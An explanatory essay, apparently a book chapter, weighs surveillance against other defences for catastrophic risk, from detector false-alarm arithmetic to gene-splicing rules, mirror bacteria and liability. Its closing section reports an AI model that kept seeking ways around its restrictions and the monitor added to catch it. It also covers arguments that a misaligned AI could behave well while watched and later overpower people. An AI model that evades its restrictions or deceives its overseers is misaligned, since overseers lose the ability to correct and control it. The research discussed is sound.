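Any system that searches a whole population for plotters will miss some and accuse some innocent people. Suppose again that 8,200 of the world's 8.2 billion people are plotters. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them finds 8,118. If it also flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it flags 8.2 million, or about 1,000 for every plotter it finds. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent reduces the ratio to about 100 to one.

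Bostrom expects that, after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even this standard, the detector would have to clear 9,999 out of every 10,000 innocent people. He also mentions a policy of imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Among people exactly at that limit, there are 99 innocent people for every plotter, which is close to the hundred he expects the public to accept.

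The ratio gets much worse if plotters are rarer. The table compares 8,200 plotters with 82, again with a detector that catches 99 per cent of them.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Per plotter found, with 8,200 plotters | Per plotter found, with 82 plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | 8,200 | about 1 | about 100 |

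These figures assume that the detector screens each person once, but freedom tags would screen people continuously. If the 0.01 per cent rate applied each day, the system would raise 820,000 false alarms a day, or about 300 million a year.

The detector would also miss 82 of the 8,200 plotters. If each of them destroyed a city of a million people, 82 million people would die. If each could release a pathogen that killed billions, catching 99 per cent of plotters would be no protection. The detector would have a 99 per cent chance of catching all 8,200 only if its miss rate were no higher than about one in 800,000. Designers can usually make a given detector catch more plotters only by letting it flag more innocent people.

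A false alarm need not lead to prison. Suppose investigators examine everyone the detector flags, clearing 99 per cent of the innocent people and recognizing 99 per cent of the plotters. At the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, 82,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, about ten for every plotter. But the investigators would have to examine 8.2 million people, perhaps within days, and the number of plotters who escaped would rise from 82 to 163. Bostrom suggests that suspects might wear freedom tags instead of going to prison, or merely lose access to dangerous equipment. These milder penalties would harm innocent suspects less, but they would also do less to stop a determined plotter.

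### Control that nobody can undo

A society can correct false alarms as long as their victims can complain and somebody has the power to change the system. The more serious danger is that preventive control could remove the means of correcting its own mistakes. Bostrom himself warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a narrow interest group captured it, the rulers might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

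Countries now learn from one another's political mistakes. People could compare life in East and West Germany, and about three million East Germans left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" in this way. They would have no other country to move to or to compare with their own.

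The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about lasting totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. He thinks their main weakness was succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to more normal lives. A regime could try to keep its future leaders faithful by isolating them from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind its freer rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders safely. Caplan therefore considers any movement toward world government the main political danger, and any technology that makes succession easier the main technological danger.

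*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says past totalitarian regimes fell because of external forces, internal resistance and gradual changes in values. The Khmer Rouge, who killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in less than four years, lost power because Vietnam invaded. A totalitarian world government would have no other state to invade it, and a High-tech Panopticon could find resisters before they organized, which would leave only a change in the rulers' own values to end the regime.

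Dictators have also depended on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to obey. Bostrom notes that a centralized police force run by artificial intelligence might reliably suppress all resistance. He adds that rulers would then have less reason for mass killing, because they could stay in power without it. Their regime would still be no easier to remove.

One of Caplan's readers, Herb Kahler, replied on Econlib that a world government would lack the foreign enemies whom dictators use to justify emergency powers. This is a fair point about ordinary world governments, but it is weaker against one that exists to prevent doomsday attacks, since that government could cite the threat of an attack to justify emergency powers forever.

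Caplan's estimate, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or half the yearly risk that gives a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century. He admits the number involves guesswork and says he has never lost sleep over the danger. But the estimate is an average over all possible futures, including many in which no world government ever forms. If one already existed and had universal surveillance, the chance would presumably be much higher. Caplan finds it particularly frightening that exaggerated fears of doomsday might become the reason for building such a government.

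### Two permanent errors

Irreversibility seems to be a reason not to build the system of control as well as not to risk the attack. As Wiener warns, precautions against one catastrophe can cause another.

When both errors are permanent, the comparison depends on how likely and how bad each one is. Suppose that without control the chance of ruin is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that control would cut that chance by 80 per cent but add a yearly risk of permanent tyranny. In the table, the two outcomes count as equally bad.

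| Policy | Yearly risk of ruin | Yearly risk of tyranny | Chance of avoiding both for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10 in 10,000 | none | 90% |
| Control, higher risk of tyranny | 2 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 89% |
| Control, lower risk of tyranny | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

Control is slightly worse than no control in one case and much better in the other. The only difference between the cases is a tenfold change in the risk of tyranny, and nobody can estimate that risk to within a factor of ten. The table also assumes that a society without control has no risk of tyranny, but that risk could be real. Bostrom's frightened public might well hand power to a dictator after the loss of several cities.

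Defenders of control can answer that extinction is worse than tyranny, because people living under a tyrant may one day overthrow him. This reply is strong if the attack would kill everyone, but much weaker if it would cause civilizational devastation. The world recovered from the wars of the Three Kingdoms, which may have passed Bostrom's threshold, but by definition it could not recover from a truly permanent tyranny. For disasters near the lower end of Bostrom's range, irreversibility may therefore be a stronger argument against control than against the attacks.

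Another reply is that people could design controls they can later correct. Wiener describes regulation with scheduled reviews, often every five or ten years, so that officials can change rules that turn out badly. Car airbags show how this can work. They saved adults but killed some children, so regulators required children to sit in the back and carmakers designed airbags that adjust to the passenger. In this case, the deaths were easy to see and nobody gained power from the faulty design.

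Surveillance powers have been harder to withdraw. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set 16 powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 permanent, and the other two lapsed only in 2020. Expiry dates are also risky when a single attack could be fatal, because the danger may outlast the powers.

Nielsen asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could be designed, which would detect catastrophic plots and protect liberty at least as well as today's institutions do. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they are possible. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. Yet technology companies have done less harm with such knowledge than he would have expected. He adds that governments have usually built surveillance systems with little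 outside oversight and no effective competition, which leaves many designs untried.

The comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring, because Apple cannot imprison anyone and its customers can buy another phone. A system that had to stop every plot would need the power to arrest people and could not let anyone opt out. Nielsen has no finished design, and he thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept a regime like Bostrom's.

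### When precaution forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) finds a similar conflict in environmental law. Some versions of the precautionary principle make the creators of a possible risk prove that it is acceptable, and require regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. Sunstein calls this "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both create risks and the principle forbids them both. A strict reading would rule out both a High-tech Panopticon and leaving eight billion people unwatched, because nobody can prove that either is safe.

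Sunstein (2006) later defended a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, arguing that precautions against worst-case scenarios make sense when catastrophe is possible. One reason he gives is that people sometimes underestimate expected losses. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that 1.23 billion people will die amounts to 123,000 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody dies. Politicians also tend to delay precautions that they would have to pay for now but whose benefits would come much later.

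His remaining reason is the difference between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. One common rule for uncertainty is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule works well for asteroids, since telescopes that search for them cost little and cannot oppress anyone. It gives little guidance about the Panopticon, because the worst outcome might be extinction with or without surveillance. A plotter could escape detection even under surveillance, and people might live under a tyranny until then. The narrower principle is therefore most useful for precautions that have no catastrophic worst case of their own.

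### Doubts about the danger and about the governors

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias), objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government but not for new drawbacks. Bostrom left the drawbacks aside because people already know them. Hanson replies that anyone who studies the distant future should search equally hard for unnoticed dangers of government.

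Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. Many people in the technology industry think they are, but he had yet to see data showing this over time for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer attacks. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a lone person could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years earlier. The Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 other people by crashing an airliner, but centuries earlier an arsonist in a crowded wooden theater could have killed as many. Hanson also cites Anders Sandberg, whose index of how deadly weapons are rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as deadly as a Kalashnikov rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

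This evidence counts against the idea that the danger is already growing steadily. It is less informative about the chance of a sudden discovery, which is what Bostrom fears. In 1938, no trend in the power of explosives would have revealed that a single bomb would destroy a city seven years later.

Hanson worries more broadly that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against writing general rules to deal with extreme cases, and he thinks the same applies to policies for the distant future. For any unlikely story in which weak government lets the world end, someone can tell another unlikely story in which strong government enslaves it, and weighing the two may be very hard. He also thinks existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing their response to fears about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. He suggests making governments better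 at their work first, so that giving them more power would bring the benefits with fewer of the drawbacks.

Other critics object that the power to prevent a disaster does not ensure that rulers will use it that way. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe nuclear first strike trivial, because the world authority could ban such attacks. But governments already have the power to solve many domestic problems, and they often protect favored industries instead. A world authority would also have reasons to develop dangerous technology itself. Bostrom suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons in case a disarmed country tried to rearm, and it would need powerful AI to interpret the recordings from eight billion tags. If it also suppressed any research that might weaken its hold on power, it could block the vaccines and other defenses that would have made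 so much control unnecessary.

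## Keeping errors small enough to learn from

Societies can take many measures between waiting for attacks and watching everybody. Some reduce the most damage an attack can do, so that the society can still investigate and rebuild. A vaccine, for example, can limit how many people a germ kills, even though it cannot stop anyone from releasing it. Other measures make experiments safe, so that researchers discover a danger in a sealed laboratory rather than in a city.

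### Genetic engineering and nuclear power

Morone and Woodhouse found American regulators doing both, often without a deliberate plan. They studied five hazards, including pesticides and damage to the ozone layer, and put together five strategies from what they saw:

1. Protect against the possible hazard, by banning the riskiest activities, containing accidents or limiting the harm they do.
2. Proceed cautiously, and prepare for the worst credible case instead of the likeliest one.
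3. Test the risks before accidents reveal them.
4. Learn from experience.
5. Set priorities, because nobody can study every risk at once.

The early protection keeps mistakes small, and regulators tighten or loosen it as they learn. Morone and Woodhouse looked only at accidental harm, so nobody in their cases was trying to get around the precautions.

Research on recombinant DNA, which splices genes from one organism into another, came closest to the ideal. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that can cause tumors in animals into a human gut bacterium. Colleagues feared that an infected laboratory worker might start an epidemic of an unknown disease, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of scientists called for a pause in the most worrying work, and researchers observed it voluntarily. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much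 of the research, issued rules.

The rules banned six classes of experiment, including releasing altered organisms outdoors and giving drug resistance to disease-causing microbes. For other experiments, the precautions depended on the hazard. The most dangerous work the NIH allowed required airlocks, decontaminated air and shower rooms. Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, usually a laboratory strain called *E. coli* K-12, so that anything that escaped the building would probably die.

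Researchers then tested the danger. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within days. Over two years, investigators checked 64 laboratory workers who handled the strain with only standard precautions and never found it in their stools. To try to make something harmful, scientists inserted a virus's DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and far less often than the virus itself did. The NIH relaxed its rules in steps, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any class of experiment.

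The tests left some doubts. *E. coli* can settle in people who are taking antibiotics, and critics pointed out that the one illness in mice had followed a route that did not exist before gene splicing. The NIH was also regulating research it funded. But it loosened the rules gradually, so it did not have to rely entirely on one test.

Nobody could test a nuclear power plant in this way, because a deliberate meltdown would have been dangerous and would have shown only one of the many ways an accident can unfold. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore began by building most early reactors in the Idaho desert, far from population centers. By the late 1950s, it required every reactor to have a containment building that could withstand the worst accident the commission considered credible.

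Reactors then became much more powerful. The largest one operating in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but in 1966 companies ordered 21 that were six times as powerful. If the core of such a reactor melted, it might burn through the floor, and engineers could no longer guarantee that the containment building would hold. From 1967 the commission relied mainly on preventing meltdowns, with backup pumps, separate power lines and stronger emergency cooling. This was much harder because engineers had to foresee every chain of failures that could cause a meltdown, not just estimate the worst accident a building would have to contain.

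They did not foresee what happened at Three Mile Island in March 1979. A valve stuck open, but the instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency supply. They took more than two hours to find the mistake, and by then part of the core had been without water. Much of the core shattered and some of it seems to have melted, but the containment building trapped most of the radioactive material. A presidential commission expected negligible effects on people's physical health.

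Morone and Woodhouse think the two public debates ended differently because scientists could test one danger but not the other. In 1975 a government study put the chance of the worst plausible reactor accident at one in a billion per reactor per year. The American Physical Society disputed the study, and experts were still arguing about it ten years later.

### The record since 1988

The United States has not had a nuclear power disaster, but other countries have. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building of the American type. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the early deaths there at about 35 and projects about 4,000 more from cancer. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. The article projects almost no deaths from radiation at Fukushima and attributes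 about fifty to the evacuation. The evacuation figure now looks far too low, since Fukushima Prefecture has counted more than 2,000 deaths from the hardships that followed the earthquake, tsunami and accident. Both countries could still investigate what had failed. For comparison, the article cites an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010.

Morone and Woodhouse were wrong to think that damage to the ozone layer might turn out somewhat smaller than scientists had first feared, and that international cooperation was improbable. British scientists had already reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals responsible. The layer is now slowly recovering.

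The American government has gone back to bans in genetics. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which gives germs new abilities such as spreading more easily. The head of the NIH called this the first explicit prohibition on such work in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The 1976 rules had already forbidden similar experiments that gave drug resistance to dangerous microbes.

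Microbiologists disagree about the new policy. The American Society for Microbiology fears that it will hinder the response to future outbreaks, and one of its officers would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. This ban may also be harder to relax on the basis of evidence, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to inhale an altered influenza virus, whereas volunteers could safely swallow K-12.

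### Ways to lower a ceiling

Dividing a system into separate parts limits the harm a single attack can do. If a company has 10,000 computers on one network, a malicious program may reach them all. If the company splits them into 100 unconnected networks of 100 computers each, one break-in can reach only 100. An attacker can still damage all 10,000, but he has to break in 100 times, and the company may learn how he does it before he finishes. The separation also makes work less convenient, because staff can no longer share everything.

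Reserves shorten the time that damage lasts. A large electrical transformer can take more than a year to build, so a country with spares could recover much sooner from an attack on its grid. But the world usually holds only a few months' supply of grain, which would not last through a dark, cold year after a nuclear war.

For a contagious disease, the ceiling depends heavily on how many people each case infects. Suppose a germ kills 30 per cent of those who catch it, as smallpox did, and each early case infects three others. The table shows results from a standard model in which everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behavior.

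| People infected by each early case | Share of population infected | Share killed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 17% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 9% |
| Fewer than 1 | Almost none | Almost none |

Reducing transmission by 60 per cent would bring the death toll below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent, and reducing it by more than two-thirds would make the outbreak die out. Several partial measures together could achieve this. If cleaner air prevented 40 per cent of infections and masks prevented half of the rest, each case would infect only 0.9 others. Air filters work even against airborne germs nobody has identified. But people also infect one another at home, and stopping a germ as contagious as measles, which one person can pass to a dozen or more, would require a reduction of over 90 per cent.

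A vaccine has to match the germ, so its value depends on how quickly it can be developed. Governments and vaccine developers have set a goal of developing one within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases start at one and double every week, there will be about 20,000 after 100 days. If doctors take five weeks to notice the disease and the vaccine takes another 100 days, there will be about 640,000, and factories will still have to make the doses.

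Proposals for surviving the worst case include underground refuges that crews would occupy permanently, with their own supplies. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has argued that such refuges would add little, because submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. Refuges would also barely reduce the death toll. They could save the species, but their occupants would need records, equipment and training to work out what had gone wrong.

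### Three layers of defense

These measures work at different stages of a disaster. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) distinguishes three layers of defence. Prevention reduces the chance that a catastrophe starts, response reduces the chance that it becomes global, and resilience reduces the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that prevention fails, that response then fails, and that resilience fails after both. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organizes a plan for American biosecurity in a similar way, with separate chapters on detecting an attack and working out who was responsible.

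Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk. If prevention fails 50 per cent of the time and response fails 10 per cent of the time, cutting prevention's failure rate by five percentage points lowers the total risk by a tenth, while the same cut to response's failure rate halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually go to all three layers, since the cheapest improvements in each layer soon run out. Large asteroids are an exception. Nobody could do much between the impact and the worldwide damage, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food.

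If three layers each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. They fail together much more often if a single event, such as a world war, can disable them all. In the table, each layer still fails one time in ten overall, but some of those failures have a shared cause.

| Chance of an event that disables all three layers | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
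| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 93 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 |

If each layer of defence fails one time in ten, and a shared cause disables all of them 5 per cent of the time, three layers together still fail about half as often as one. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still fail one time in ten. At Fukushima, one earthquake and its tsunami disabled both the main power supply and the backup.

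Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not model such interactions, but they recommend protecting the layers from shared weaknesses, such as poor international cooperation. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the crowding made it impossible to use the normal separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. They also repeat the advice not to keep the plan for a power failure on a computer.

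### Defense that needs no central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. He calls this "d/acc" in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. His examples include air filtration, rapid vaccines and software that is hard to break into.

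Buterin's case is partly political. People who can protect themselves cheaply have less need for a powerful authority, and nobody has to decide in advance who is dangerous. He mentions Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay independent without a strong central government. An air filter removes a virus no matter who released it, and a ruler can't use it to find his critics. A country that relied on such defenses would avoid most of the permanent errors that preventive policing risks.

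The main objection is that some attacks may have no affordable defense. Air filters don't protect against a nuclear explosion, and a country that wanted its cities to survive one would have to bury them or spread them out. Defense can also be expensive because it has to work everywhere, while an attacker can look for an unprotected place.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if very powerful AI arrived before the defenses were ready. He would start with legal liability, and if that were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. That would be a large exception to his program's aim of avoiding central control.

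### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria might be another danger without an affordable defense. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and the DNA double helix twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Its parts would fit one another, so its own chemistry would work normally, but they would not fit the molecules of other organisms.

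An immune system relies partly on cutting up an invader's proteins and recognizing the pieces. The enzymes that do the cutting would have trouble with mirror proteins, much as a right hand does with a left glove. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many antibiotics might not work on them. Mirror bacteria would also have trouble using much ordinary food because of its handedness, but they might live on nutrients that have no handedness.

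In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had worked toward creating such an organism, warned against it in the journal *Science* and published a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) notes that the report considered both deliberate and accidental routes to disaster. Filters and vaccines might protect some people, but it would be impossible to filter the air of every farm and forest.

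The immunologist Perrin told the American Association of Immunologists that the warning said too little about how immune systems might respond and about the many drugs that might help. One of the report's authors replied that the whole world could suffer if the bacteria got out of control (AAI, 2025). The danger is not immediate, since nobody can yet make such an organism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

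By late 2026 institutions had acted mostly through recommendations and funding restrictions. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, refused to fund work aimed at making mirror organisms, as ECOticias reports. The American policy of July 2026 barred federal funding for mirror-life research. But no government had passed a law against such research, according to 虎嗅网's September article, and some scientists thought a ban premature.

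Much of the remaining disagreement is about where research should stop. Mirror molecules, unlike mirror bacteria, have obvious uses. They could make good drugs because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses. But the techniques for making them could also help someone build a mirror cell. BBC Science Focus reports that a United Nations scientific board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to build one was growing, since laboratories had already made several mirror parts, including enzymes. The National Academies in Washington held a workshop on governing the steps that lead to a complete mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a related debate in the journal *Nature* over whether researchers should also stop working on some mirror molecules.

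### How much a narrow ban can replace

Mirror bacteria are unusually suitable for a narrow ban. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria seem to offer little benefit to anyone, so a ban would sacrifice little and few governments would be tempted to cheat. Building a mirror bacterium would also take years, rare skills and a great deal of money.

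Enforcing a narrow ban takes far less surveillance than searching for every possible plotter. Suppose 200 laboratories worldwide, with 50 staff each, could do the crucial work. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people would flag about ten of those 10,000 staff, compared with 8.2 million people if it screened the whole world. Inspectors could also focus on the few companies that sell the necessary mirror-image chemicals.

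This advantage lasts only while the work remains difficult. If a student could assemble a mirror cell from a kit, enforcing a ban would again require watching millions of people. The ban therefore has to stop the early steps, before anyone develops methods that would make the later ones easy.

The bans so far also have gaps. The American policy does not yet cover privately funded research. It also exempts purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless certain foreign institutions are involved, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This exemption may be reasonable because a design on a computer infects nobody, but someone else could build the agent. Detection would help to enforce a ban, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may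 now be able to detect mirror life.

Narrow bans work less well where useful and dangerous research look alike, as the dispute over tuberculosis shows. For mirror bacteria and a few similar cases, they could make general surveillance unnecessary for a long time, but they do not protect against a dangerous discovery that nobody foresaw.

### Paying for the accident that did not happen

Liability is a form of trial and error in that it makes whoever causes a harm pay for it afterwards. It can therefore cover dangers that no regulator has thought of. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers in its own work, which it usually understands better than the government does.

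The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when liability fails. One problem is that the injurer may be unable to pay. Suppose a laboratory worth $100 million has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a $5 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society. But the laboratory can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

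Shavell adds that injurers may also escape a lawsuit, for instance because the harm appears years later or nobody can trace it to them. In both situations he sees a stronger case for safety rules that apply before any accident. An unrecoverable harm is the extreme case of both, since nobody could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to hear the lawsuit.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company's AI system causes a small accident that could have been far worse, he wants courts to make the company pay punitive damages for the larger risk as well as compensation for the actual harm. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and he would drop that requirement in these cases.

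In a simple version, the extra charge equals the expected yearly loss from the catastrophe divided by the yearly chance of the small accident. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 million a year. If it also has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a small accident of the same type, the court would add $100 million to the damages for that accident. On average, the company would pay $10 million a year in extra charges before any catastrophe, while people are still alive to collect the money. This gives it a reason to spend up to $10 million a year on removing the danger.

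If the small accident were ten times rarer, the charge would be $1 billion, and many companies could not pay it. Weil would therefore require them to carry insurance. An insurer would want to know how likely the accident was before setting a price, and might insist on precautions.

The calculation depends on the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the jury's estimate is ten times too high, so is the charge, and juries are unlikely to do better than the physicists who argued for ten years about reactor accidents. The proposal also requires small accidents that resemble the large one, but the first escape of a mirror bacterium might be the catastrophe.

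The threat of a lawsuit would hardly deter terrorists, who seldom have much money and may expect to die, but it might make their suppliers more careful. If a company that makes DNA to order had to pay for the harm caused by a weapon that a customer built with it, the company would have a good reason to check who its customers were.

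## The dispute over learning from AI failures

Weil wrote his proposal for artificial intelligence (AI). AI experts disagree about whether people can learn enough from small failures to prevent a large one. Part of the danger is that criminals or terrorists will use AI systems as weapons. The other part is misalignment, in which a system pursues something its developers did not intend. A misaligned system could work around defenses much as a terrorist would.

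In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide the worst dangers from AI by whether humanity could recover, and argue that existential risks require prevention because nobody could learn from the failure. Few people in the debate dispute that. The disagreement is over whether AI could do unrecoverable harm, and how much people could learn beforehand from weaker systems. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has argued that developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think those lessons will fail when they matter most. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will gain overwhelming power quickly, and want societies to get better at absorbing harm.

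### Releasing systems in order to learn from them

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared misuse. OpenAI's 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company changed its approach. OpenAI used to expect AI to leap suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. Before such a leap, all developers can do is practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects steady progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It therefore releases systems step by step and studies how people use and misuse them, which it calls iterative deployment.

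How much smaller steps reduce the danger depends on how much developers learn between them. Suppose that one large jump in ability would carry a 40 per cent chance of an unrecoverable failure, and that developers instead take ten steps, each a tenth as large. If they learn nothing along the way and each step carries a tenth of the risk, or 4 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is still about 34 per cent. If what they learn from the first step cuts the risk of each later one to 0.4 per cent, the total chance falls to about 7 per cent.

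OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it accepts that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way. It might then test them in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release technology the AI developed rather than the AI.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company had misrepresented its own past. It had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so in his view its caution in 2019 was already iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought that OpenAI's new reasoning favored release unless someone could prove an immediate danger. This is a serious problem if the worst failure is unrecoverable, since the proof might be the disaster itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought OpenAI's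 document was strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the company's best example of learning from failure. OpenAI had let some staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model often kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models gave up, which the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the old tasks, the new safeguards caught far more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

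In this case the failure did little damage, OpenAI noticed it, and the fix seems to have worked. But OpenAI could suspend access only because it still controlled the model. By November it relied more on checks before each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

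### The test that developers cannot repeat

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before a system could overpower humanity and the time after. Before that point, developers can shut down and retrain a system that misbehaves, but afterwards a system with the wrong goals could stop them. Safety methods therefore have to work the first time, under conditions nobody has been able to test.

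They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground as often as they like but cannot reach once it has left. In 1999, after more than 35 years of sending probes to other planets, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program produced figures in American units and another read them as metric. NASA found the mistake and flew other missions, but people could not recover in this way after an AI had overpowered them.

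Some AI failures might appear only when it is too late to correct them. A cashier who has never stolen may be honest or may never have been alone with the safe, and years of camera footage cannot show which. Similarly, a misaligned system might behave well as long as misbehavior had no chance of succeeding. Observing weak systems for longer would then make developers more confident without making the systems safer.

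The time available to learn might also be short. In the MIRI essay *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, describe how, at the board game Go, AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. They see no reason for progress in other fields to stop at the human level. They would expect human extinction if researchers used anything like current methods to build AI far more capable than people, but they add that governments could avert this with a sufficiently aggressive response.

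Go is unusually well suited to fast progress because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every defeat. A program that runs a company or designs a medicine gets slower and less certain feedback. Go shows that AI can pass quickly through the range of human ability, but not how quickly it would do so in the skills needed to overpower people.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most direct reply to the argument in a 2022 essay about his disagreements with Yudkowsky. He accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they could still learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. For instance, researchers can train a weak model to deceive and check which methods detect the deception. They can also give a model a fake opportunity to escape and see whether it tries. If each new system is only slightly more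 capable than the last, the older one can help people check the newer one.

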